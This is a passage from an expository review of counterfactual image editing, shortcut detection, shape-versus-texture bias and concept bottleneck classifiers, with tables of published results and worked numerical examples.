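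DiDAE shifts the numbers that represent a photograph along a direction corresponding to one property, as far as that property varies in real pictures. A diffusion model then turns the new numbers back into an image. Reusing the noise inferred from the original photograph is meant to keep the pose and layout the same.

To decide which edits to draw, the program first approximates the classifier with a linear formula. Suppose this formula gives a photograph a score of 0.6, where a negative score means the other class, and each unit along the "water jet" direction lowers the score by 0.2. The label changes after three units. If a move of four units stays within the range found in real pictures, the score ends at −0.2 and the program draws the edit. It then runs the real classifier on the new image to check that the label changed, and runs the foundation model again to check that the image moved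 along the intended direction. Only edits that pass both tests count as *verified*, and the program ranks the directions by their number of verified edits.

This check makes a large difference. For a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, one direction changed the formula's answer in 309 pictures but produced only 4 verified edits. The direction for water jets changed the answer in 444 pictures and produced 92 verified edits.

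DiDAE is also fast. In a test on faces with a blond-hair classifier, it made about 14 edits per second, while DiME, ACE and SCE took between half a minute and a minute per edit. Speed matters because a shortcut may affect only a few pictures, so finding it may require editing many.

The team measured how many label changes were meaningful with a test that Bender and Morik (2026) define in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*. An edit passes only if it also changes the prediction of a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the first. Noise that exploits one network's weights should fail this test. On the blond-hair task, 58.9% of DiDAE's attempts passed, compared with 96.5% for SCE and at most 25% for DiME and ACE.

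Bender and colleagues found that SCE often painted masks and textures onto faces and that these changed both classifiers' answers, which makes SCE's high score less impressive. They therefore give more weight to a practical test, in which they retrain the classifier with the edits and measure how much of its error disappears on pictures without the spurious correlation. DiDAE's edits removed 35.5% of the error on blond hair, and SCE's removed 23.4%. On simple drawings of squares, SCE did better, removing 90.6% against DiDAE's 77.0%.

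### Guiding the search with concepts

Oueslati and colleagues build the classifier into the diffusion model. Partway through each denoising step, their network predicts named concepts, and a user can switch one on or off. The program then moves the picture towards the new concept values, while a second term keeps it close to the original. A gradient mask limits the edit, and the whole process takes a single pass. On CelebA, the method changed the label at least as often as earlier methods and kept the pictures closer to the originals.

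The user chooses which concept to edit, so the intended change is clear. But this also makes the method unsuitable for finding a factor that nobody listed. If "watermark" isn't among the concepts, the user can't switch it on. The edits also explain the classifier inside the generator, so they don't directly reveal the shortcuts of a separate classifier already in use.

### Finding shortcuts that researchers planted

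The most direct test is to give a classifier a known shortcut and check whether the search finds it. Bender and colleagues tested DiDAE's ranking this way in three settings.

| Task | Known shortcut | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the number 128 among several printed numbers | The number 713 | The true number and the shortcut took the top two places among about 1,000 directions |
| Crocodiles and lizards | The surroundings | Two edits of the animal ranked first, followed by three of the surroundings |
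| Fireboats and lifeboats | A water jet | The water jet ranked first |

The fireboat test was easier than it sounds because the team selected the training pictures using the dictionary's own water-jet direction, which guaranteed that the dictionary contained the shortcut. A real shortcut may not correspond to any single direction.

In a fourth test, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars in ordinary ImageNet photographs, without planting anything. The ranking put a feature of the car body first, railway tracks second and graffiti third. Earlier researchers had reported graffiti as a spurious feature of freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. When an edit removed the car and left only a view along empty tracks, the classifier labelled the picture "freight car". However, the shortcut rarely caused errors on real photographs. Among the test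 pictures with tracks, the classifier mislabelled one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars.

Delzer and Bender provide less direct evidence from a wider range of shortcuts. In each training set, 98% of one class had one value of the shortcut and 98% of the other class had the opposite value. They generated four edits per picture with SCE and used a second classifier, trained on balanced data, to check whether each edit changed the true class. If an edit changed the first classifier's answer but not the true class, as with the bolder watermark, they added it to the training data with the original label. They then retrained the first classifier's last layer. The table shows its accuracy before and after retraining, averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut.

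| Task | Shortcut | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Boldness of the watermark | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Breast cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 78.7% |

Retraining wouldn't have helped this much if few of the edits had involved the shortcut. But the study doesn't report how often an edit exposed the shortcut, and no person had to recognise it. Bender also helped to develop the retraining method, so the test isn't fully independent.

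The method failed on a second version of the tissue data, in which only one class was strongly linked to a hospital. Accuracy stayed at 75.4%. Some edits changed the cells and others mainly changed the colour, and all looked plausible to Delzer and Bender. Without expert knowledge of tissue, they couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

An alternative is to cluster heatmaps by similarity and check whether the clusters reveal the classifier's different strategies. Delzer and Bender found this unreliable. In the watermark data, the clusters identified 30 non-smiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only 20% of them did. For gender and blond hair, they found no usable clusters. However, the clusters revealed two patterns that nobody had planted: a black bar across some tissue images, and the background colour in the hair photographs.

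### Treating pixels as causes

A third approach treats each pixel as a variable and the classifier's output as the effect, then looks for the smallest set of pixels whose values account for the label. It uses no named factors or learned direction. Its only causal equation is the classifier itself, so it leaves out the causes of the pixel values, such as the patient's anatomy or the scanner.

The theory comes from *actual causation*, which concerns the causes of one particular outcome. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the standard definition. The simplest test is whether changing the suspected cause would change the outcome, but this test fails when there is more than enough evidence for the outcome. Suppose a classifier labels a brain scan "tumour" if at least two of three regions are bright, and all three are bright in this scan. Darkening any one region leaves the label unchanged,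 so the test finds no cause.

The Halpern–Pearl definition also allows changes to other variables. If one region is already dark, darkening either of the others changes the label, so all three regions count as causes. Researchers can grade causes by *responsibility*, 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing the cause affects the label. Here k is 1, so each region has a responsibility of 1/2.

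An explanation can identify the smallest set of regions that keeps the label when everything else is dark, or the smallest set that changes the label when darkened. In this scan, any two of the three bright regions meet either definition, so there are three equally small sets of each kind. A program that reports only one pair gives a correct explanation but leaves out a region that matters just as much.

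Programs cannot test every set of pixels, since even a small scan of 128 × 128 pixels has 2^16,384 possible sets. They therefore have to test larger regions first and accept an approximate answer. They also have to replace the pixels they remove with something. On some brain scans, fluid appears dark, so a classifier could treat a black patch as evidence for a diagnosis.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* judges edited scans by how close they are to the original, but a scan that meets this standard may still be one that couldn't come from a real patient. Finding a small set of pixels also doesn't identify which property of them affects the classifier. If the pixels cover part of a tumour, the classifier could be using the tumour's brightness, edge or position.

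### From an edit to a named factor

An edit that changes the label proves that the classifier responds to that edit, but the auditor has to rule out several other explanations before concluding that the classifier relies on a particular factor.

The generator may have limited what the search could find. If it can't draw a bold watermark, the search has to change the label another way, and the classifier's reliance on the watermark stays hidden. A generator trained on the same biased pictures as the classifier may also make the watermark bolder whenever it adds a smile. When the label then changes, the auditor can't tell whether the smile or the watermark was responsible. Even DiDAE, which is supposed to change one property at a time, often redrew the whole scene when it edited the railway tracks.

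Changing the label by editing the mouth shows that the mouth can affect the answer for that face, but it doesn't rule out other influences, such as the watermark. SCE looks for these by blocking the changes it has already made, so that the next edit has to change the label in a different way. This works when the features occupy separate parts of the picture, but not when they overlap. DiDAE can separate overlapping features if its dictionary has a direction for each. Neither method can show that it has found every influence, so failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists.

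Finally, someone has to decide what the edit changed, and automatic names are unreliable. In the freight-car test, the direction named "bin" changed the body of the car, and "tracks" referred to a central view along a receding line rather than to rails anywhere in the picture. Bender and colleagues discovered this only by comparing pictures before and after the edit. On ImageNet, the paper's first author, who knew about the planted water jet, decided which directions were spurious.

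The auditor should therefore treat the name as a hypothesis and test it on new photographs. For the watermark, the auditor would change only its boldness, on both smiling and non-smiling faces, and measure the effect as for any listed factor. If the label rarely changes, the original edit probably changed it by altering some other feature, or the classifier relies on the watermark for only a few faces.

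## Training a classifier with one output per factor

The audits described so far are meant to identify which factors an already trained classifier uses. Sauer and Geiger built their counterfactual generative network (CGN) mainly to train a new kind of classifier that labels a picture's shape, texture and background separately.

### Three outputs on one network

The classifier is a modified ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 turns the image's features into a score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Sauer and Geiger replaced this layer with three layers that all receive the same features.

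Each training step uses 512 images, half of them from the CGN, which combines a shape, a texture and a background from independently drawn classes. If the classes are "cottontail rabbit", "head cabbage" and "valley", the shape output is trained to predict "cottontail rabbit", the texture output "head cabbage" and the background output "valley". Because the texture class is independent of the shape class, a shape output that relied on texture would do no better than guessing on the CGN images.

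The other half are real photographs with one label each. For these, the program averages the three outputs' scores and compares the average with the label. This keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary photographs, but it also lets the shape output use texture on them without penalty as long as the average is right. Sauer and Geiger found that a smaller share of generated pictures gave worse results, while a larger share lengthened training without improving results.

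### Reading the three labels

In Sauer and Geiger's main example, an image has the shape of an ostrich, the texture of a strawberry and an underwater background. An ordinary classifier labels it "strawberry". The new classifier labels the shape "ostrich", the texture "strawberry" and the background "diving". For a normal photograph of an ostrich, all three labels are "ostrich".

The three labels show that the classifier recognised the outline and that the texture points to a different class. With only the label "strawberry", a reader couldn't tell whether the classifier had failed to recognise the outline or had recognised it but given the texture more weight. The three labels can also show when a correct answer rests on weak evidence. In their replication, Bagad and colleagues show a photograph of a castle for which the shape output was "plate rack", the texture output "palace" and the background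 output "castle". The final label, "castle", was correct, but only the background output matched it.

The labels need some interpretation because all three outputs choose from the same list of objects. A savanna, for example, is labeled an "ostrich background", while a classifier built on named concepts could label it "grassland".

The final label comes from averaging the logarithms of the three outputs' probabilities, which ranks the classes in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. The average hides disagreement and can even produce a label that wasn't the most probable class in any output. For a photograph of a submarine, Bagad and colleagues' three outputs gave "submarine", "abacus" and "Arabian camel", and the final label was "lumbermill". This can happen if, for example, every output gives "lumbermill" a probability of 0.20, while the shape output gives "submarine" 0.60 and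 the other two give it 0.01. The products are then 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.008 for "lumbermill" and 0.60 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00006 for "submarine", so "lumbermill" ranks higher because all three outputs give it a moderate probability.

In most of the mixed pictures that Bagad and colleagues inspected, the shape output was right but the other two outputs outweighed it. A user who sees only the final label misses the information that the three outputs were meant to provide. A user who sees all three can calculate exactly how much each one contributed to the label. But an output's contribution is the contribution of its factor only if each output uses its own factor and no other.

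### Results on digits

The digit experiments are simpler because the classifier has one output, which is trained to predict the shape. In the hardest data set, Wildlife MNIST, each digit has its own striped texture and its own veined background. Shape, texture and background all indicate the digit in the training images, but only shape does in the test images, so a classifier that relies on texture or background scores about 10%, the same as guessing. The table shows Sauer and Geiger's test accuracies.

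| Training method | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Wildlife MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures only | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original pictures and an ordinary generator's | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Learning not to learn | 81.8% | 69.9% | 11.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, 2 environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, 5 environments | not tested | 78.9% | 76.8% |
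| Original pictures and the CGN's | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The second row shows that additional pictures don't help much if they repeat the old combinations. The two rival methods try to remove the shortcut without new combinations. "Learning not to learn" discourages features that reveal a chosen bias, here colour. "Invariant risk minimisation" looks for a rule that works across several *environments*, which are sets of pictures that differ in the strength of the spurious correlation. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the CGN's user decides in advance that shape is the factor to keep, while invariant risk minimisation has to learn this from the data.

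Bagad and colleagues came close to most of these results, but on Wildlife MNIST they reached only 62.8% with original and CGN pictures together, compared with 81.4% with CGN pictures alone. Sauer and Geiger's paper describes training on both, while their published code uses only CGN pictures, which might explain the shortfall. The original pictures probably lowered accuracy by making the texture shortcut useful again. On coloured digits, though, adding them raised accuracy from 92.3% to 95.9%.

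The two teams also disagree about whether to reuse noise across pictures. Sauer and Geiger found it better to generate several pictures with different labels from the same noise, and suggest that these counterfactual images give a more stable signal than pictures with fresh noise. Bagad and colleagues varied the number of pictures per noise sample and saw no significant effect.

To find out what the digit classifiers had learned, Bagad and colleagues measured how well their heatmaps overlapped with the digit. The overlap was greater after training on CGN pictures in all three data sets. This is good evidence that the classifiers relied less on the background, but heatmaps can't show whether a classifier used the digit's shape or its texture. A second analysis, on coloured digits, is more informative about shape. In the classifier trained on CGN pictures, the features of 4, 7 and 9 were close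 together, as were those of 3, 5 and 8, and the digits in each group look alike. The classifier trained on the original pictures didn't group them in this way.

### Finding the causal factor by its stability

In these experiments, Sauer and Geiger assumed that shape determines the correct label. They also tested whether a program could identify shape as the causal factor by applying the rule behind invariant risk minimisation, under which a factor counts as causal if its link to the label is equally strong in every environment.

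A counterfactual generative network (CGN) was trained on digits with coloured backgrounds, and its images were used to train three classifiers, one for each factor. The classifiers were then tested in environments that differed in how strongly the colours correlated with the digit.

| Correlation between colours and digit | Shape classifier | Digit-colour classifier | Background-colour classifier |
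|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.05% | 58.72% | 82.47% |
| 95% | 85.08% | 62.69% | 87.96% |
| 100% | 85.14% | 65.05% | 90.16% |

The shape classifier's accuracy hardly changes, so the rule selects shape. Choosing the most accurate classifier would have selected background colour in two of the three environments. The changes in accuracy are also about the size we would expect. A classifier that scores 90.16% when the background always matches should score about 0.9 × 90.16 = 81% when it matches nine times out of ten, plus a few correct guesses made by chance.

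This rule depends on the environments being different. If every environment showed cows on grass equally often, grass would look as stable as the shape of a cow. Sauer and Geiger could vary the correlation between digit and colour because they coloured the digits themselves. For ImageNet, they again assumed the causal structure.

### Results on ImageNet

Sauer and Geiger evaluated the three-output classifier with two measures. The first is *shape bias*, which Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) introduced in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Their test uses *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as the cat with elephant skin mentioned earlier. A standard ResNet-50 gave that picture a score of 63.9% for "Indian elephant". The test has 1,280 such images in 16 broad categories. Shape bias is

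n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s is the number of images that the classifier labels by their shape, and n_t the number it labels by their texture. The formula leaves out images that receive any other label.

The second measure is the *background gap*, from Xiao and colleagues' tests with pasted backgrounds. It is the accuracy when the background comes from the object's own class minus the accuracy when it comes from a random class.

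The table lists three shape biases for each CGN-trained classifier, for the shape, texture and background outputs in that order. Accuracy is measured on ordinary ImageNet photographs, using the averaged output. Stylised pictures are ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of various paintings, which makes their texture useless for classification.

| Training pictures | Shape bias | Accuracy | Background gap (points) |
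|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.1% | 7.3 |
| Stylised only | 81.4% | 60.2% | 9.4 |
| ImageNet and stylised | 34.7% | 74.6% | 7.4 |
| ImageNet and CGN, original study | 54.8%, 16.7%, 22.9% | 74.0% | 3.3 |
| Small ImageNet and CGN, replication | 49.1%, 20.5%, 25.7% | 56.2% | 4.9 |

The shape output follows shape much more often than an ordinary ResNet-50 does, but is about two points less accurate. The texture and background outputs behave much like the ordinary network.

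Of the 4.0-point reduction in the background gap, 2.8 points come from lower accuracy on images with matching backgrounds, where the background helps. Accuracy on those images fell from 86.2% to 83.4%, while accuracy with random backgrounds rose from 78.9% to 80.1%. The paper also reports a single gap instead of one per output, so it doesn't show whether the shape output relies on backgrounds less than the others do.

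Bagad and colleagues lacked the resources to train on all of ImageNet, so they used a version with about 35,000 training photographs instead of more than a million. Their results follow the same trends. They describe shape bias as the share of all test images labelled by shape, which isn't the usual formula. If they calculated it that way, the two studies' figures would be hard to compare.

They also tested the CGN-trained classifier on three sets of unusual pictures, which Sauer and Geiger had not done, and it did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on all of them.

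| Test pictures | Ordinary ResNet-50 | CGN-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Photographs that classifiers find difficult | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 11.8% |
| Stylised pictures | 19.2% | 17.2% |

This comparison isn't a fair test of the claim that CGN pictures make a classifier more robust, though the results seem to contradict it. Both networks were first trained on the full ImageNet, but only the CGN-trained one was then trained further on the small collection. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by almost 19 points, so the small collection may explain its other losses too. As a share of accuracy on ordinary photographs, the CGN-trained network's accuracy was higher than the other network's on stylised pictures (30% against 25%) and lower on sketches (21% against 32%). A fair test would compare it with an ordinary ResNet-50 given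 the same further training without the CGN pictures.

### Does the shape output use only shape?

A shape bias of 54.8% means that, when the shape output predicted either the shape's class or the texture's class, it predicted the texture's class 45.2% of the time. This suggests that the shape output also uses texture, but the ratio alone doesn't prove it, because a classifier can predict the texture's class by chance.

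Suppose an output ignores texture, recognises 20% of the shapes, and spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other 15 categories. It then gives the texture's class for 80%/15 = 5.3% of the images, so its shape bias is 20/25.3, or 79%. If it recognised only 7.5% of the shapes, its shape bias would be 55%, almost exactly the published figure. An output that uses both shape and texture can therefore have the same shape bias as one that ignores texture and is bad at recognising shape.

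The first explanation is more likely. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of convolutional networks on the cue-conflict images. When answers were limited to a preselected set of classes, the networks recognised 20% of the shapes on average. If the shape output recognised as many without using texture, its shape bias should be closer to 79%. The shared features and the loophole for real photographs could both explain why the shape output still uses texture.

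The test's definition of shape is also broader than the CGN's. Shape in a cue-conflict image includes lines inside the object, while the CGN's shape is only the silhouette. Kim and colleagues found that performance on the test's shapes was related mainly to performance on edge drawings, and not to performance on silhouettes. The shape output may therefore score lower on the test because it was trained to ignore inner details.

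### Problems with the cue-conflict test

The test has several other weaknesses that affect these results. Kim and colleagues point out that shape bias is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they stored networks' numbers with less and less precision, accuracy fell but shape bias on this test rose.

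Shape bias also depends on which answers the networks are allowed to give. When they could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they recognised 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures, which gives a shape bias of 16%. With the limited choice, they recognised 20% of the shapes and 30% of the textures, which gives a shape bias of 40%. Papers also combine results in different ways. For example, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median across categories. Shape biases from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

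*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that cue-conflict images favour texture because it fills the background as well as the object. This may help explain the background output's low shape bias of 22.9%, since the background of a cue-conflict image shows the texture's class. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) retested 86 models with the texture removed from the background. Shape bias rose consistently, and ordinary networks gained about as much as they would have from training on stylised pictures. The networks themselves hadn't changed, so the increase can't have come from better shape recognition.

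Doshi and colleagues therefore measured shape recognition directly. They generated 72 pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit only if it recognises both, so weakening its response to texture doesn't raise its score. Training on stylised pictures raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on this score. How much models favoured the object over the background correlated more strongly with this score (0.76) than with shape bias (0.32).

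Kim and colleagues built a replacement test that shows shape and texture in separate pictures. It uses ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. For each picture, the network scores 1 divided by the rank it gives the correct class, so ranking it second scores 1/2. Texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average shape and texture scores. A ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict test. The new figure doesn't correct the old one, because the team chose classes with especially clear shapes or textures and the pictures contain no conflict between the two.

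### The dispute over texture bias

Sauer and Geiger started from the finding that ImageNet classifiers rely on texture much more than on shape. Burgert and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict test can't establish this, because it measures which cue determines the prediction when shape and texture disagree, not which one the network relies on for ordinary photographs. They instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained.

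| What the edit weakened | Ordinary ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Texture, by smoothing surfaces | 80% | 98% |
| Overall shape, by shuffling a 3 × 3 grid of pieces | 83% | 97% |
| Local shape, by shuffling a 6 × 6 grid of pieces | 28% | 76% |
| Colour, by converting to grey | 92% | 100% |

They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, and have no inherent texture bias. A ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62% of its accuracy without local shape. Classifiers of medical images relied more on colour, and classifiers of aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

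This conclusion has its own weakness, because shuffling small pieces may simply do more damage than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, from simple image features that don't depend on the networks under test. The damage done by an edit is

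1 − J_edited / J_clean.

For instance, if J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues then compared blurring, which weakens texture, with warping, which distorts shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape after all.

Jiang and colleagues used different edits as well as matching the damage, so their result doesn't directly overturn the earlier one. Blurring also weakens edges. By one of their measures, a typical blur left 57% of the original edge structure, while Burgert and colleagues' smoothing left 86%, so damaged shape could explain some of the accuracy lost to blurring. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on the edits, models and image features they chose.

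Part of the dispute is about what counts as shape and what counts as texture. Burgert and colleagues count an ostrich's eye or beak as local shape, but a CGN generates the details inside the outline as part of the texture. A network that relies on such details would look shape-based in Burgert and colleagues' study and texture-based in the CGN study.

The rise in shape bias from 21.4% to 54.8% is good evidence that training with CGN pictures made the shape output more likely to follow shape when shape and texture conflict. It is much weaker evidence that this output recognises shapes better or has stopped using texture. *The Shape of Events* (2026) likewise describes a higher shape bias in its own results as a shift in preference, not a strict reduction in reliance on texture.

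For a more direct check, an auditor could use the CGN to change only the texture, keeping the silhouette and background fixed, and count how often the shape output's label changes. If the output used only shape, its label would never change. Passing this test wouldn't guarantee the same behaviour on photographs, because the output was trained on pictures from the same generator, so the auditor should repeat the test with a different generator.

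## Building a causal graph of concepts into the classifier

The three outputs of Sauer and Geiger's classifier all name object classes. A concept bottleneck model instead has one output for each named concept, such as "black wings" or "pointed beak", and computes the label from those outputs alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They used it to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs, and to identify bird species in CUB's photographs, with 112 attributes as the concepts. The parts of the model that predict concepts and labels train together on a weighted sum of penalties for wrong labels and wrong concepts.

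### Correcting one concept

A bottleneck is useful mainly because a person can correct it. If the model misses a bone spur, a radiologist can set "bone spur" to present, and the model recomputes the grade.

Suppose the score for a label is A + B, where A and B are the predicted strengths of two concepts. The model predicts A = 0.3 and B = 0.15, so the score is 0.45, and a person then corrects A to 1. An ordinary bottleneck leaves B unchanged, so the score rises by 0.7. If the model also contains the equation B = 0.5·A, then B rises to 0.5 and the score rises by 1.05. This can save the person from correcting B separately, but if B really is 0.15 in this picture, the equation has introduced a new error.

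Corrections do not always help. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested several bottleneck designs on an artificial task with robots. Corrections helped most models when the concepts were well chosen, but could lower accuracy when a program had generated the list of concepts. One design responds to a correction by inserting a learned vector for "present" or "absent". For concepts that its detector couldn't recognise, the two vectors were almost identical, so the correction made little difference.

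### Equations between the concepts

The *causally reliable concept bottleneck model* of De Felice and colleagues builds equations like B = 0.5·A into the classifier. It takes a list of concepts and a causal graph without loops, and processes a picture in three steps.

1. A neural network converts the picture into a separate list of numbers, U_i, for each concept and for the label. These lists stand in for the noise terms of a structural causal model.
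2. A small network for each variable converts U_i into weights, θ_ij, one for each direct cause of that variable.
3. The model predicts the concepts without causes directly from their U_i. It then works down the graph, computing every other variable as V_i = Σ_j θ_ij·V_j, where the sum covers its direct causes.

Since the weights depend on the picture, the equation might be B = 0.5·A for one photograph and B = 0.9·A for another. Each decision therefore has a simple formula, while the model as a whole can represent complicated relationships. The drawback is that a reader can see that the model used 0.9 for a picture but not why. De Felice and colleagues claim only to have found a usable approximation of the true equations.

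The table gives label accuracy on their four image tasks. "Concept embeddings" is a rival design that describes each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number and has no causal graph.

| Task | Ordinary network | Simple bottleneck | Concept embeddings | Causal bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits: odd or even | 91.2% | 93.9% | 93.7% | 94.2% |
| CelebA: mouth slightly open | 75.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
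| Birds: survival, with some invented concepts | 60.3% | 56.8% | 56.2% | 58.1% |
| Chest X-rays: collapsed lung | 80.0% | 76.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% |

The causal graph reduces accuracy very little. It probably doesn't explain the gains over the simple bottleneck on faces and X-rays, because concept embeddings perform about as well on those images without a graph. Both the graph model and concept embeddings let information beyond the named concepts pass from the image to the label.

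To test the effect of corrections, the team replaced predicted concepts with their true values, starting at the top of the graph, and measured accuracy on everything further down. The causal bottleneck improved more than the other models, and with fewer corrections. Part of this advantage arises because the measure counts downstream concepts as well as the label, and a simple bottleneck never updates those concepts.

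Later comparisons of label accuracy alone were less favourable to the causal bottleneck. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, found that several designs gained about equally from corrections on ordinary CelebA pictures, with the causal bottleneck slightly ahead. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, used seven facial attributes to predict smiling. The causal bottleneck's accuracy barely changed over the first few corrections and rose only after more than five.

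A graph can also block an unwanted influence. De Felice and colleagues invented a hiring rule for CelebA in which "attractive" affects "qualified", and "qualified" and "pointy nose" together determine "should be hired". They then fixed "qualified" and measured the causal concept effect of "attractive" on the hiring decision. In their model, the effect was 0.0%, because "attractive" could affect the decision only through "qualified". In a simple bottleneck, the effect rose from 12.3% to 21.9%, because every concept feeds the decision directly.

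This test changed the value of "attractive" inside the classifier but left the photograph unchanged. The weights in the hiring equation come from the photograph, so a more attractive face could still receive more favourable weights. An auditor would have to edit the photographs to check for this.

### Other ways to spread a correction

A correction is evidence about what a picture shows, so in Pearl's terms it is closer to seeing than to doing. Suppose smoking causes bronchitis and a doctor corrects "bronchitis" to present. The patient is now more likely to be a smoker, because bronchitis is more common among smokers. Intervening to cause bronchitis, written do(bronchitis = present), would leave the probability of smoking unchanged. The causal bottleneck treats the correction as an intervention, because it passes corrections only from causes to effects, and so it ignores the evidence that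 the correction provides about smoking.

#### Reasoning graphs

CREAM, a model by Kalampalikis and colleagues, uses a *reasoning graph* that need not be causal. For photographs of clothing, the graph leads from "clothes" to "tops", then to the labels "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt". CREAM removes every connection in the network that the graph doesn't allow. The graph may include two-way links between correlated concepts and groups of mutually exclusive concepts.

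To spread a correction, the program works back from the corrected value to the internal number that would have produced it, then runs the network forwards again. This resembles abduction followed by prediction, although Kalampalikis and colleagues make no causal claim. Users also have less to correct because only six of the eight clothing concepts feed directly into the label.

CREAM took 1.8 times as long to train on the clothing pictures as a simple bottleneck, while the causal bottleneck took 12.2 times as long. On birds, CREAM's species accuracy was 72.9%, close to the simple bottleneck's 73.8%. But its concept accuracy was only 86.8%, while the best rival reached 94.2%.

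#### Causal probabilistic circuits

Chen and Zhao keep the neural network and the causal graph separate. The network estimates each concept from the picture. A *probabilistic circuit*, a network of sums and products that can calculate probabilities exactly, contains the causal graph and the usual frequencies of the concepts. After a correction, the circuit calculates how probable each combination of concepts is under that intervention, without looking at the picture. The model then multiplies the two estimates,

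P(concepts) ∝ P_network^(1−α) · P_circuit^α,

where α sets the weight of the circuit. For example, suppose the network gives concept B a probability of 0.2, while the circuit gives it 0.9 after a correction to A. With α = 0.5, the combined probability is 0.6. With α = 0.9, it is about 0.86.

On ordinary test pictures, this method clearly beat its rivals on only one task, adding two handwritten digits. Its advantage was much larger when the team rotated the pictures by 180 degrees, which reduced the network's concept accuracy on the digits from over 92% to below 20%. After one digit was corrected, the method beat the next-best model by 23% on these rotated pictures.

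The digits suited the method because Chen and Zhao had drawn their values from a causal network they defined themselves. They also set α to 0.9 for all the altered pictures. In the cases they examined with rotated pictures, accuracy kept rising as α increased to 1, so the best strategy was to ignore the network's remaining estimates and rely on the corrections and typical combinations. On ordinary pictures, the best α was 0.3. The model cannot yet detect which kind of picture it has received.

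#### Latent classes

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) spreads corrections without a graph. The model learns *latent classes*, each a typical combination of concepts. One latent class contains several species of uniformly black birds, including blackbirds, a crow and a cowbird. Within a latent class, the model treats the concepts as independent.

Suppose a photograph is equally likely to belong to a "black bird" class and a "pale bird" class. Black wings have a probability of 0.9 in the first class and 0.1 in the second, and a black throat has a probability of 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The model initially gives a black throat a probability of 0.5. If a person confirms that the wings are black, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the "black bird" class to 0.9, and the probability of a black throat to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Confirming a black throat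 would raise the probability of black wings in the same way. Corrections should work in both directions like this, but the model can't predict what would happen if somebody painted the wings.

Park tested the model on bird images, always correcting the concept it was least certain about. The table compares it with a bottleneck that passes only 0s and 1s to the label, and with a stochastic bottleneck, which links concepts through their correlations. The last two columns give the average accuracy over the whole sequence of corrections when 20% of the user's answers are wrong. In one, the model treats every answer as correct, and in the other it allows for the error rate.

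| Model | No corrections | Five corrections | 20% wrong, trusted | 20% wrong, allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-or-1 bottleneck | 67.3% | 76.8% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 69.9% | 87.5% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Latent classes | 72.4% | 96.9% | 82.3% | 93.7% |

Reaching 96.9% after five corrections is impressive, but the bird dataset makes it easier because its attributes are labelled by species. Each answer therefore gives information about the species even if the photograph doesn't show the feature. Spreading corrections also risks spreading mistakes, as the fourth column shows. When the models treated every answer as correct, the latent classes had no advantage. Allowing for mistakes restored the advantage, but this requires a rough estimate of how often users are wrong.

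### Information hidden in the concepts

A concept's value can carry more information than its name describes. Suppose a bottleneck gives "black wings" a value of 0.91 for one species and 0.95 for another. A person reads both as "black wings", but the part of the model that predicts the label can use the difference to tell the species apart. This *leakage* makes the explanation misleading, and it can make corrections harmful, because setting the value to exactly 1 erases the extra information.

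Kalampalikis and colleagues measure leakage as

Λ = max(0, accuracy with predicted concepts − best accuracy with true concepts).

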